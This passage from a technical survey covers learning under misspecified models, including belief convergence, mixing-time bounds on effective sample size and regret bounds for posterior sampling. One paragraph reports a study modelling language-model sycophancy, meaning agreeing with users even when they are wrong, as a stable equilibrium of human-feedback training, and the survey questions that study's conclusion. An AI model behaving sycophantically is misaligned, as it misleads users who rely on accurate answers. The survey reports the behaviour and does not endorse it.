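Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, avoid this problem by raising the odds to a small power. With a power of 1/4, the factor becomes $0.6\times3^{-1/4}+0.4\times3^{1/4}$, or about 0.98. The standard argument then applies again, because a nonnegative quantity whose expected value never rises must converge. If some power keeps this factor below 1 for every rival whenever the learner is nearly certain of a hypothesis, then a learner who starts nearly certain of it is very likely to become fully convinced. The result holds even if the data depend on the learner's beliefs, as they do when the learner acts on those beliefs.

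They also give a condition for convergence from any starting belief. It involves removing any hypothesis that predicts worse than some other hypothesis at every belief the learner could hold, then repeating this with the beliefs that are still possible. If only one hypothesis is left and the data depend continuously on the learner's beliefs, the learner converges to it.

Small influences can have very large effects when learning slows because new observations become less informative as the learner grows more confident. Frick and colleagues consider consumers who decide one after another whether to adopt a new product of unknown safety. Each consumer has some private information and can see what earlier consumers did. If they all judge each other's risk tolerance correctly, they learn how safe the product is. But if they all slightly underestimate it, more people adopt the product than they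 expect, and they take this as evidence that others have favorable private information. As they grow more confident, their choices depend less on their private information, so each choice reveals less about safety. Even a tiny error about risk tolerance eventually outweighs what the choices reveal, and everyone becomes confident that the product has the highest possible level of safety, whatever its real level.

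### Beliefs that keep moving

Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a false model of demand can keep changing its price forever. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the monopolist can charge 2 and sell 34 units on average, for an average revenue of 68, or charge 10 and sell 2 units on average, for an average revenue of 20. The monopolist believes that average demand is $a-b\times\text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true values, $a=42$ and $b=4$, are outside these ranges.

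If the monopolist keeps charging 2, the best-fitting hypothesis is $a=40$ and $b=3$. This predicts sales of 10 units and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the monopolist raises the price and then sells only 2 units. But if it kept charging 10, every best-fitting hypothesis would predict more revenue at a price of 2. The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is to charge 2 35 times out of every 36, with $a=40$ and $b=10/3$, which makes both prices appear to earn about 66.7.

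This describes the monopolist's behaviour even if it doesn't randomize. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the posterior eventually depends only on how often the agent has taken each action so far. When the share of low prices is below 35/36, the low price is optimal under the best-fitting hypothesis, so the share rises; above 35/36, it falls. The share therefore converges to 35/36 even though the price keeps changing. The paper also gives examples in which even the action shares never converge.

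In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study agents that use Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis from the posterior at every step. They classify everything that can happen with two actions and two hypotheses. If the hypotheses favour different actions, the result depends on which hypothesis each action's outcomes support.

For example, suppose a firm considers two hypotheses about average demand at price $p$: $12-p$ and $8-p$. The best price is 6 under the first and 4 under the second. Actual average demand is $12.5-1.5p$. At a price of 6, the firm sells 3.5 units on average, which is closer to the 2 predicted by the second hypothesis than to the 6 predicted by the first. At a price of 4, it sells 6.5 units on average, which is closer to the 8 predicted by the first hypothesis than to the 4 predicted by the second. So at either of these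 prices, the sales favour the hypothesis under which the other price is best.

Dai and colleagues call this the self-defeating case and prove that the firm's beliefs never converge. Over time, the distribution of its beliefs across independent runs approaches a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the prior. The belief process is still ergodic, because averages over one long run match averages under this distribution. In this example, the two prices push the log odds in opposite directions with equal strength, so the firm charges each price half the time in the long run. The low price of 4 earns 26 on average and the high price earns 21, so the firm loses an average of 2.5 per step compared with always charging the low price.

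If average demand is $7.5-0.5p$ instead, sales at each price support the hypothesis under which that price is best. In this self-confirming case, chance early on determines which price the firm settles on permanently. The firm earns 27 per step if it settles on 6 and 22 if it settles on 4.

In the remaining case, one hypothesis fits better whichever action the agent takes, and the agent becomes certain of it. Dai and colleagues list the long-run average regret here as zero, but that holds only if the better-fitting hypothesis leads the agent to choose the better action. Suppose two actions have average rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. A hypothesis that predicts 0.9 and 1.0 fits far better than one that predicts 3 and 2, but it leads the agent to choose the worse action.

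With more than two hypotheses, the average push on the posterior is a mixture of the pushes from each hypothesis's preferred action, weighted by the posterior. If no mixture of these pushes cancels out, the agent can't stay undecided among all the hypotheses, and its beliefs move towards a smaller set. The same test applies to the remaining hypotheses. Dai and colleagues expect that the more hypotheses there are, the less often an agent will keep switching among all of them forever, although it may still keep switching among a few.

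In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models trained on human feedback. In their model, an AI system can't distinguish approval from accuracy, so approval biases its estimate of what is correct. Depending on the rewards, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) either becomes a stable equilibrium or alternates with honest answers. To find which actions can persist, the researchers start with all possible actions and repeatedly remove those that are not optimal under any belief the remaining actions could produce.

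Xu and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3, and report that the models' behaviour matched the predicted patterns. They conclude that such failures are structurally necessary, but these tests can't support that conclusion. The underlying theorem is about a learner whose beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting hypotheses and whose actions become optimal given those beliefs, and matching behaviour doesn't show that a language model learns this way.

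### Noise that a learner can separate out

Some influences are so complex that no learner could model them, but a learner can still keep them from biasing what it needs to know. For example, a robot may be learning to move around a room where a television is playing. Its camera images depend on both its position and the programme. Consecutive images of the screen are related, so the robot can't treat the television as independent noise, and a full model of the images would have to predict the programme.

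An exogenous block MDP describes this situation. It has a controllable state, such as the robot's position, and an exogenous state, such as what the television is showing. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory*, give an algorithm that learns to recognize the controllable state and predict how actions change it. The number of steps it needs doesn't depend on how many exogenous states there are. Their proof assumes that:

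- the exogenous state changes independently of the agent's actions;
- no observation can come from two different controllable states;
- each action has a deterministic effect on the controllable state, and the agent can get from any controllable state to any other;
- the agent knows an upper limit on the number of controllable states;
- the exogenous process settles to a single long-run distribution, and the agent knows an upper bound on its mixing time, although in practice it may have no way to find one;
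- for each controllable state, the class of classifiers includes one that recognizes it perfectly.

The algorithm repeats a fixed sequence of actions. Because their effects are deterministic, the robot eventually cycles through the same loop of positions, so it can return to a position repeatedly without anyone resetting it. It waits long enough between samples that what the television is showing barely depends on what it showed at the previous sample. The samples from each position are then almost independent, and the robot can use them to train classifiers that ignore the screen. The number of steps grows at most linearly with the assumed bound on the mixing time. Levine and colleagues tested the algorithm on two toy problems.

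The last assumption is a form of realizability. The robot needs perfect classifiers for its own position, though not a true hypothesis about the television. The first assumption rules out the route example, where the rival responds to the agent. If the television changed channel whenever the robot approached it, the robot could no longer treat the programme as background.

*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) does not try to learn the exogenous state, which it assumes is irrelevant to control. In other problems, an exogenous influence affects the reward, so the agent has to learn about it. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives the example of a shop that manages its stock. The shop's orders affect its stock level but not customer demand. If the shop records demand in full, it can use one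 sequence of demands to calculate what any other ordering policy would have earned. But if it records only sales, it can't see how much more customers would have bought when it ran out, so its orders bias the data again.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) proves that the main terms of the regret in such problems depend on the number of exogenous states but not on the number of controllable ones, and that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on exogenous states. The number of exogenous states didn't matter for the robot, because it could learn to move around without knowing what was on the screen.

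## Finite-sample bounds for prediction: mixing time and episode length

The robot that Levine and colleagues describe has to wait between samples, because consecutive images of a television are too alike to count as separate evidence. Any learner whose observations depend on earlier ones has the same problem. Finite-sample bounds measure its effect by giving a number of observations after which, with a chosen probability, the learner's error on fresh data is below a chosen level.

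The bounded-loss inequality doesn't provide such a number, because it doesn't limit when the learner's errors occur.

### The effective sample size of a two-state chain

Suppose a machine switches between two states with probability $q=0.01$ at each step, much as the earlier agent moved between two rooms. A learner makes 10,000 consecutive observations, recording 1 for state 1 and 0 for state 2, and uses these values to estimate the long-run share of time the machine spends in state 1. The true share is one half.

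Two observations $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $(1-2q)^k=0.98^k$, which is still 0.82 after ten steps. Write $\rho$ for 0.98 and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of one observation, which is 1/4. In a long run, the average of $n$ observations has a variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho^k\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The last factor is 1.98/0.02 = 99. Independent observations would give a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the effective sample size is $n/99$, or about 101 for the 10,000 observations. The standard error of the estimated share is about 0.05, about ten times what it would be if the observations were independent.

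A Bayesian learner that assumes independent flips of a coin with a fixed bias doesn't allow for this. Its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.005, so it is far too confident. Tempering with a learning rate of $\eta=1/99$ would widen the posterior to about the right width, but choosing that rate requires knowing $q$.

The effective sample size also depends on what the learner is estimating. Whether the machine switches at a given step is independent of whether it switched before, so every transition is an independent observation for estimating $q$. After 10,000 steps, the standard error for $q$ is about 0.001. A learner whose hypotheses are two-state Markov chains therefore soon predicts the next state about as well as possible. But if it allows the two switching probabilities to differ and calculates the long-run share from its estimates of them, the standard error of that share is again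 about 0.05, because the run contains only about 100 switches whatever model the learner uses.

### Dividing by the mixing time

*Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) states the usual rule that $N$ dependent observations are equivalent to about $N/t_{mix}$ independent ones. The machine's mixing time is 35 steps, so the rule gives 286 independent observations for this run. The exact number is 101, and the rule ignores constant factors of this size.

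A bound based on mixing time can also be far too pessimistic. A machine that switches nine times in ten has the same mixing time, 4 steps, as one that switches one time in ten. But the frequent switcher's observations tend to alternate, so their errors cancel, and 10,000 of them estimate the long-run share as precisely as 90,000 independent ones.

The standard proof of the rule uses blocking, which *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) traces to Sergei Bernstein in 1927. In the simplest form of blocking, the learner keeps only every $K$th observation. Let $\beta(K)$ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the state $K$ steps ahead and the long-run distribution, averaged over the current state. For the two-state machine, $\beta(K)=\frac12\times0.98^K$.

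With $K=400$, the learner keeps 25 of its 10,000 observations, and $\beta(400)$ is about 0.00015. One can then construct 25 independent observations that all match the kept ones, except with probability at most 24 × 0.00015, or about 0.4%. Any theorem about 25 independent observations therefore applies to the kept ones, with about 0.4 percentage points added to its failure probability.

The learner doesn't have to discard the remaining observations. Kumar, Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow Matching for Transport Between Markov Processes*, split a run into $K$ interleaved sequences, apply the argument to each, and combine the results without assuming that the sequences are independent. The guarantee is still the one for $N/K$ observations. $K$ must be several times the mixing time for the match to be close enough, so blocking gives this run the guarantee for 25 observations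 instead of 101.

### Many short episodes or one long run

Now suppose the learner resets the machine to state 1 every 100 steps. The 10,000 observations form 100 episodes, which are independent of one another whatever the mixing time. The machine is in state 1 after $t$ steps with probability $\frac12(1+0.98^t)$. Averaged over an episode, this is

$$\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{1-0.98^{100}}{100\times0.02}\approx0.72$$

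The machine spends 72% of its time in state 1 during these episodes, compared with 50% in the long run. The standard error is about 0.03, down from 0.05 for the single run, so the learner's estimate is more precise but centered on the wrong value. Adding episodes doesn't correct this, and a Bayesian who assumes independent flips becomes certain that the bias is 0.72. This follows from Berk's theorem if we treat each episode as a single observation.

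Discarding the beginning of each episode doesn't help enough either, because the machine is in state 1 with probability 57% even at the last step. Longer episodes do help, and with 1,000 steps the average falls to 52.5%.

The bias comes from always starting in state 1. If each episode started in a state chosen uniformly at random, the 100 episodes would give an unbiased estimate, about as precise as one from 177 independent observations. But in general, whoever resets the machine would need to know its long-run distribution already, or run it for several mixing times before each episode.

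A learner with the right hypothesis class can correct for the starting state. It estimates the two switching probabilities from the 9,900 transitions within episodes and calculates the long-run share from them. The standard error is about 0.056, nearly as small as for the single run. The learner relies on realizability instead of long observation, because it assumes that the switching probabilities are the same at step 5,000 as at step 50. If the machine overheats after 150 steps and then sticks in state 2, no 100-step episode will show it.

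### When every observation counts

A learner can sometimes do better than the rule implies. Suppose the two-state machine makes one part per step, and the part is good with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. A learner that sees the state and fits a separate rate for each state is in the realizable case. After 10,000 steps it has seen about 5,000 parts from each state, and its standard errors for the two rates are about 0.004 and 0.006, the same as if the parts were independent.

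Another learner fits one rate to all the parts. The best single rate is 0.6, but this learner's estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the same as it would have with 265 independent parts. A single rate is too low throughout each long stretch in state 1 and too high throughout each stretch in state 2, so the learner's errors take as long to average out as the states do. Given the state, the first learner's errors are pure chance and don't persist from one step to the next.

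Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, prove a general result of this kind for a learner that predicts a quantity $Y_t=f_\star(X_t)+W_t$. The inputs $X_t$ may be strongly dependent, and the noise $W_t$ averages zero whatever came before. The learner chooses the function in its class with the smallest total squared error. If the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance, this function also has the highest likelihood. Ziemann and Tu assume that $f_\star$ is in the learner's class and show that, after a "burn-in" period, the error shrinks at the same rate as with independent data. The mixing time affects only the length of the burn-in.

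Their other main condition, trajectory hypercontractivity, limits how far a hypothesis's errors can be concentrated in rare situations. Write $f$ for the difference between a hypothesis and the truth. The condition requires constants $C$ and $\alpha>1$ such that, averaging over a run of length $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t \|f(X_t)\|^4\Big]\le C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1T\sum_t \|f(X_t)\|^2\Big]\Big)^{\alpha}$$

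Every class satisfies this if the inputs come from an aperiodic Markov chain with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. But $C$ can be large. If a hypothesis is wrong only in a state with long-run probability $p$, the left side is $1/p$ times the square of the mean squared error. With $\alpha=2$, $C$ therefore has to be at least 1,000 if some hypothesis in the class is wrong only in a state that occurs once in 1,000 steps. The learner has to see that state a few times before it can correct the mistake.

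Ziemann and Tu report a 2020 lower bound by Nagaraj and others for linear regression on dependent data. Without realizability, no method can avoid losing a factor of the mixing time in the worst case. Ziemann and Tu also describe later work that allows false models, but its rates get worse as mixing slows, as the lower bound suggests they would.

Tu and colleagues study linear regression with $d$ inputs and $m$ independent episodes of length $T$. They assume that the true relationship is linear and, roughly, that the inputs vary enough in every direction over an episode, but they don't assume ergodicity. Once $m$ exceeds some constant multiple of $d$, the worst-case error is proportional to $d/(mT)$, the same as for $mT$ independent observations.

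When there are fewer episodes ($m$) than inputs ($d$) and test runs are as long as training episodes, the worst case is worse by a factor of $d/m$. With 20 inputs and 5 episodes, this factor is 4. The bound comes from systems that neither damp nor amplify their past, such as random walks.

Tu and colleagues show that error can also grow when test runs are longer than training episodes. If a learner has many training episodes of length $T$, its average squared error in such systems can be $T'/T$ times as large on test runs of length $T'>T$. For example, a learner trained on 100-step episodes can have up to ten times the error on 1,000-step runs. If the system amplifies past states, the error can grow exponentially with the extra length. These factors apply even though the learner's class contains the true model.

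*Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result for many episodes beyond squared error. Previously, the only widely applicable methods gave an effective sample size of $m$, by treating each episode as one observation, or of $mT$ divided by the mixing time. The proof first treats each episode as one observation and shows that the fitted distribution over whole episodes is close to the true one, with a squared Hellinger distance that shrinks like $1/m$. It then uses the fact that, near the true parameters, this squared distance is roughly the squared error in the parameters times the Fisher information of an episode, which measures how much an episode reveals about them. If this information grows in proportion to $T$, the squared error in the parameters shrinks like $1/(mT)$, so the effective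 sample size is the total number of observations, $mT$.

Both steps assume that the true distribution is in the class. The information must also keep growing with the length of the episode, and in some problems it doesn't. Suppose a heads-leaning or a tails-leaning coin is chosen at the start of each episode, and the learner wants to know how often the heads-leaning one is chosen. A hundred flips are enough to identify the coin, so further flips in the same episode add nothing. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of episodes, $m$, however long they are.

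Shekhtman and colleagues argue that many independent runs describe the data used to train large language models better than one long run does. They add that some processes, such as human dialogue, are interesting because they don't mix, so a bound that divides by the mixing time gives no guarantee for them.

### What a slow run leaves out

Even in the realizable case, a learner needs enough observations to see the states that distinguish its hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses about the machine's parts agree about state 1 and disagree about state 2. If the machine is equally likely to start in either state and stays in state 1 with probability 0.99 at each step, it spends the first $n$ observations entirely in state 1 with probability $\frac12\times0.99^{n-1}$. The data then don't favour either hypothesis, so the learner chooses wrongly at least half the time under at least one of them. To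 keep the chance of a wrong choice below 1% under both hypotheses, it needs at least 322 observations. With independent observations, the same argument gives a minimum of six.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound from the same idea, adapted from Nagaraj and others' 2020 paper. Their learner sees one run from each of two processes and learns to convert new runs of the first into realistic runs of the second. They use the method, for example, to adapt a decoder of brain recordings to a new person. For any mixing time and any target accuracy, they construct a problem with only two candidate hypotheses, one of them true, in which a learner with failure probability $\delta$ needs at least

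$$\frac{t_{mix}}{3}\ln\frac{1}{2\pi\delta}$$

transitions from each run. For $\delta=0.01$, this is about 0.9 mixing times. (Their mixing time averages over starting states instead of taking the worst one.)

This lower bound doesn't depend on the target accuracy, so it limits only the burn-in. Kumar and colleagues' upper bound is proportional to the mixing time divided by the permitted squared error, so in that bound slow mixing multiplies the data needed at every accuracy. They correctly say that the two bounds depend on the mixing time in the same way, up to logarithms. But the upper bound is much larger when the permitted error is small, and Ziemann and Tu's result suggests that it is the one to improve.

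### Whether one run can show that it mixes fast

To use any of these bounds, a learner must know the mixing time or an upper limit on it. It may have only the run itself to estimate this from.

Suppose a machine switches between two states with probability 1/10 at each step, so its mixing time is 4 steps, and a learner wants to certify from 10,000 observations that the mixing time is below 1,000. A second machine is identical, except that at each step it has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a fault mode, and the same chance of leaving it. Its mixing time is about 350,000 steps. If it starts without the fault, it has a 99% chance of avoiding the fault mode for all 10,000 steps, and until it enters that mode it behaves exactly like the first machine. A test that certifies the first machine 95% of the time will therefore wrongly certify the second at least 94% of the time. A longer run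 would rule out this fault, but the same problem would remain for rarer faults.

The argument relies on a state that the learner doesn't know about. If the learner has a complete list of states, certification can be possible. Hsu and colleagues consider reversible Markov chains with finitely many states, where "reversible" means that the chain's long-run statistics are the same forwards and backwards. From one run, without knowing any of the chain's probabilities, they calculate an interval that contains the mixing time with a chosen level of confidence. The interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) gives intervals for ergodic chains, also from a single run.

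Hsu and colleagues build their interval from an estimate of the spectral gap $\gamma$, which for a two-state machine with $q\le1/2$ is $2q$. If $\pi_\star$ is the long-run probability of the rarest state, then

$$\Big(\frac1\gamma-1\Big)\ln2\ \le\ t_{mix}\ \le\ \frac1\gamma\ln\frac{4}{\pi_\star}$$

For $q=0.01$, this places the mixing time between 34 and 104 steps, and the true value is 35.

They prove that a run of about $1/(\pi_\star\gamma)$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate the gap to within a constant factor, and that in some problems the chain may have to visit every state many times. Rare states can make the gap hard to estimate even if there are only two states and the chain mixes quickly. If the rarer state may have a long-run probability as low as 1/1000, then for any estimator that uses at most 250 steps, there is a chain with a gap of at least 1/2 on which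 the estimate is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8.

The usual mixing time depends on the worst starting state, even if the process almost never visits it. The average mixing time, the number of steps until $\beta$ falls below a threshold, can therefore be much shorter. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) points out that a learner may not know this time in advance either. The learner may then have to estimate it from the same data.

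*On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (Judd and Esposito, 2026) proves that estimating the average mixing time requires a run whose length is proportional to the ordinary mixing time. For some chains, a learner needs at least 24 mixing times to estimate when $\beta$ falls to 1/20, with a tolerance of 1% in $\beta$ and a failure probability of 1%.

The more general bound, which covers every threshold up to 1/4, uses a chain whose state is a list of $k$ bits. At each step the oldest bit drops out, and the new bit matches it with probability slightly above 1/2. This excess over 1/2 determines how much the list still depends on its starting value after $k$ steps, but each step gives the learner only one noisy observation of the excess. The required length grows like $t_{mix}/(\xi\varepsilon)^2$, where $\xi$ is the threshold and $\varepsilon$ is the relative tolerance. The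 constant in this bound is around $10^{-17}$, so the theorem shows how the required length scales but doesn't give a useful number of steps.

"Impossibility" in the title refers to runs that are too short. Judd and Esposito don't contradict the result for reversible chains, because a learner can keep observing until its interval is narrow enough. But it can't tell in advance how long that will take, since that depends on the mixing time it is trying to estimate.

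Levine and colleagues' robot can't use this approach, because it never observes the television's internal state and has no list of the possible states. Levine and colleagues argue that any algorithm in their setting, with one run and no resets, must be given an upper limit on the mixing time. A robot that trains for a day could easily mistake a television that changes channel once a week for part of the room. In the episodic version of the problem, each reset also draws a new, independent state for the television, so the learner can collect independent samples without waiting.

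Guarantees that cover the worst case can require many more steps. In one of Levine and colleagues' toy problems, a maze with eight moving distractions, their algorithm took about 41 million steps. Earlier methods took about 1,000 to 10,000, but had no finite-sample guarantee.

### How fast a posterior converges in a decision process

*Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions in Markov Decision Process* (Li and Laber, 2019) gives convergence rates for a Bayesian's beliefs about how an environment responds to actions. One theorem gives the rate in terms of the number of steps, and another in terms of the number of episodes. Both require the prior to give enough probability to hypotheses near the truth, which is a form of realizability suited to continuous classes.

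The theorem for steps also assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state–action pair. Whatever has happened so far, the average probability of each pair $(s,a)$ over the next $k$ steps must be at least $\alpha_t\,\mu(s,a)$, where $\mu$ is fixed and positive and $\alpha_t$ may shrink over time. The posterior then concentrates within a distance $\varepsilon_t$ of the truth, up to a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. If $\alpha_t$ stays constant, $\varepsilon_t$ can shrink as fast as $1/\sqrt t$, though it shrinks more slowly for larger classes. If $\alpha_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ because the agent explores less over time, the best rate falls to about $t^{-1/4}$.

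For the two-state machine, which has no actions to choose, $k=100$ works with $\mu=0.28$. The proof divides a run into windows slightly longer than $k$, so 10,000 steps contain 99 windows, close to the effective sample size of 101. However, every step should provide information about the switching probability.

The assumption must hold for every hypothesis in the class, not just the true one. The learner must therefore rule out in advance any environment that takes much longer to return to some state, and the data from a single run may not justify doing so.

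The theorem for episodes assumes that every hypothesis assigns each transition a probability within constant factors of the true one. This assumption replaces the requirement that the agent keep returning to every state within an episode. The rate depends on the number of completed episodes $N$ and is at best $1/\sqrt N$, so 100 episodes of 100 steps count as 100 observations.

Li and Laber measure the distance between hypotheses differently in this case, using weights that shrink geometrically from each step of an episode to the next. Two hypotheses that differ only about what happens late in an episode are therefore close together, and the posterior can stay divided between them for a long time without violating the theorem.

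## Regret bounds for agents that act: resets, horizons and long runs

Li and Laber's theorems describe how fast an agent's beliefs converge, but not how much reward the agent loses while it is still learning. Regret bounds put an upper limit on that loss. They depend on how long one mistake can keep reducing the agent's reward. If the environment resets, a mistake can lose the agent at most one episode's reward. Otherwise, the loss depends on how easily the agent can get back to a good state.

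### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is the method the earlier game-playing agents used to explore. In an environment that resets every $L$ steps, the agent samples one environment from its posterior at the start of each episode, follows the best policy for that sampled environment until the episode ends, and then updates the posterior.

The earlier agent always pulled lever A, which pays out half the time. It gave a probability of 0.3 to lever B paying out 90% of the time and 0.7 to B paying out 20% of the time. If each pull is an episode, an agent using posterior sampling has a 30% chance of drawing the higher rate on the first pull, in which case it pulls B. The probability of the higher rate then rises to 0.66 if B pays out and falls to 0.05 if it doesn't, but even then the agent will try B occasionally.

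Malcolm Strens proposed this method for reinforcement learning in 2000, without a guarantee. The first regret bound came from Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the Bayesian regret after $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]=O\Big(L\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(SAT)}\Big)$$

Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the episode length or the number of states doubles the bound, while doubling the number of actions or steps multiplies it by about 1.4. The average loss per step shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so an agent with episodes twice as long needs about four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

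The bound describes how regret grows much better than it predicts actual losses. Osband and colleagues simulated RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent gets a small reward at the left end and a much larger one at the right end, but must swim against the current to move right. With 20-step episodes and the constants in their proof, the bound is larger than $T$, the most the agent could lose, for about the first 16 million steps. In the simulations, the agent's total regret over 10,000 steps was about 69.

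### Where the proof uses the prior

Let $V(M,\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ over one episode in environment $M$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true environment $M^*$. In episode $k$, the agent draws an environment $M_k$ and follows the best policy for it, $\pi_k$. The expected regret in that episode is $V(M^*,\pi^*)-V(M^*,\pi_k)$. The first term is hard to work with because the agent never observes how $\pi^*$ performs.

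The proof removes this term by assuming that nature drew $M^*$ from the agent's prior. Given everything the agent has seen, $M^*$ and $M_k$ then have the same distribution, namely the posterior. The best achievable reward in each therefore has the same expected value, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(M^*,\pi^*)-V(M^*,\pi_k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V(M_k,\pi_k)-V(M^*,\pi_k)\big]$$

The right side is the difference between the reward predicted by the environment the agent sampled and the reward the agent gets. Both rewards are for the policy the agent follows, so its data can correct the error. The rest of the proof adds up these errors, which shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt N$ once the agent has tried an action $N$ times in a given state.

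The first pull of the levers shows the effect of the assumption. Suppose B pays out 90% of the time. The agent draws the wrong hypothesis with probability 0.7, pulls A and loses 0.4, so its expected regret is 0.28. But the right side of the equation is zero, since A pays out as often as the agent predicts. If B instead pays out 20% of the time, the agent draws the wrong hypothesis with probability 0.3, pulls B and loses 0.3, so its expected regret is 0.09, while the right side is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.21. The two sides are equal only when averaged over the prior, which gives 0.147 for both.

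As with the average losses discussed earlier, the expected regret in an environment with prior probability $w$ is at most the Bayesian bound divided by $w$. For $w=1/1000$, the agent needs a million times as many steps to guarantee the same average loss. If the prior excludes the true environment, the theorem gives no guarantee. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the agent can still learn slowly in hard environments under the Bayesian guarantee. It lists later methods that have tight worst-case bounds because they combine posterior sampling with optimism, overestimating the value of poorly understood actions so that the agent tries them.

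Goo and Hong (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most about $L\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with $T$. With 100 states, this is a tenth of the 2013 bound. No method can do better in the worst case if the environment's rules can differ between the steps of an episode. When the rules are the same at every step, the known lower bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt L$, and this theorem doesn't close the gap. Earlier proofs of sharper bounds restricted the prior, for example by treating different parts of the environment as independent. Goo and Hong allow any prior, but they start from the same equation as Osband and colleagues, so their result is also about regret averaged over environments drawn from that prior.

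An agent can have low regret without learning the whole environment, because it can stop testing actions that look bad. Li and Laber propose a variant that occasionally takes an action completely at random. If the probability of doing this at step $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$, the agent takes about 200 random actions in 10,000 steps. Under several further assumptions, its beliefs converge to the truth, and the number of suboptimal actions grows only slightly faster than the number of random ones.

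### One unbroken run

Without resets, the end of an episode no longer limits the cost of a mistake. Regret bounds for a single run use two other quantities instead. The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, if the agent takes the quickest route:

$$D=\max_{s\ne s'}\ \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s']$$

The bias span $h$ is the largest difference that the starting state can make to an optimal agent's total reward in the long run. For example, suppose an agent in one of two rooms can always stay where it is, but succeeds only one time in ten when it tries to change rooms. The reward per step is 0.5 in the front room and 1 in the back room. The diameter is 10. An optimal agent that starts in the front room takes ten steps on average to reach the back room and gets 0.5 less reward on each, so the span is 5. When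 rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is never more than the diameter. If the agent starts in a lobby that it can't return to after leaving, the diameter is infinite, but the span can still be finite.

A mixing time differs from both the diameter and the span because it describes the behaviour of one policy. In the same building, an agent that always stays put has an infinite mixing time, because its location always depends on where it started. In another building, each step takes the agent to a special room with probability 1/1000 and to an ordinary room otherwise, whatever the agent does. Its location is independent of its previous one, so the mixing time is 1, but the diameter is 1,000. If the special room gives a reward of 1 and the ordinary room gives none, the span is only 1, because starting in the special room adds a single extra reward.

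Peter Auer, Thomas Jaksch and Ronald Ortner proved the classic bound for the algorithm UCRL2. UCRL2 considers every environment that is reasonably consistent with the data, picks the one where the best policy earns the highest average reward, and follows that policy. It chooses again when the number of visits to some state–action pair has doubled. It needs no prior, and its regret is at most about $DS\sqrt{AT}$ in every communicating environment with $S$ states. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

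A Bayesian agent can divide up its run similarly. Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, use posterior sampling with "dynamic episodes". The agent draws a new environment when some state–action pair's visits have doubled, or when the current episode is one step longer than the previous one. The proof relies on the true and drawn environments having the same distribution given what the agent knows at the start of an episode. With the doubling rule alone, the episode's length would not be known at that point, because the drawn environment affects where the agent goes and therefore when a count doubles. The second rule gives a maximum length that the agent does know in advance.

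Ouyang and colleagues prove a Bayesian regret bound of about $hS\sqrt{AT}$. The agent doesn't need to know $h$, but its prior must give probability 1 to weakly communicating environments whose span is at most $h$. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that thinks a trap is possible. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts their algorithm to environments with countably infinite state spaces. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) gives regret bounds for episodic problems with continuous, unbounded states.

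### The best current rates

The best possible rate for a single run, up to logarithms, is $\sqrt{hSAT}$. In the two-room building, with a span of 5 and two states, this is about a third of Ouyang and colleagues' bound. Algorithms had reached this rate by 2019, but only after impractically long runs. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) compares algorithms by their "burn-in", the number of steps before an algorithm's bound matches the best rate. For the only earlier algorithm that was both optimal and computationally feasible, the burn-in was $h^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$. With a span of 5, six states and two actions, that is about $10^{44}$ steps.

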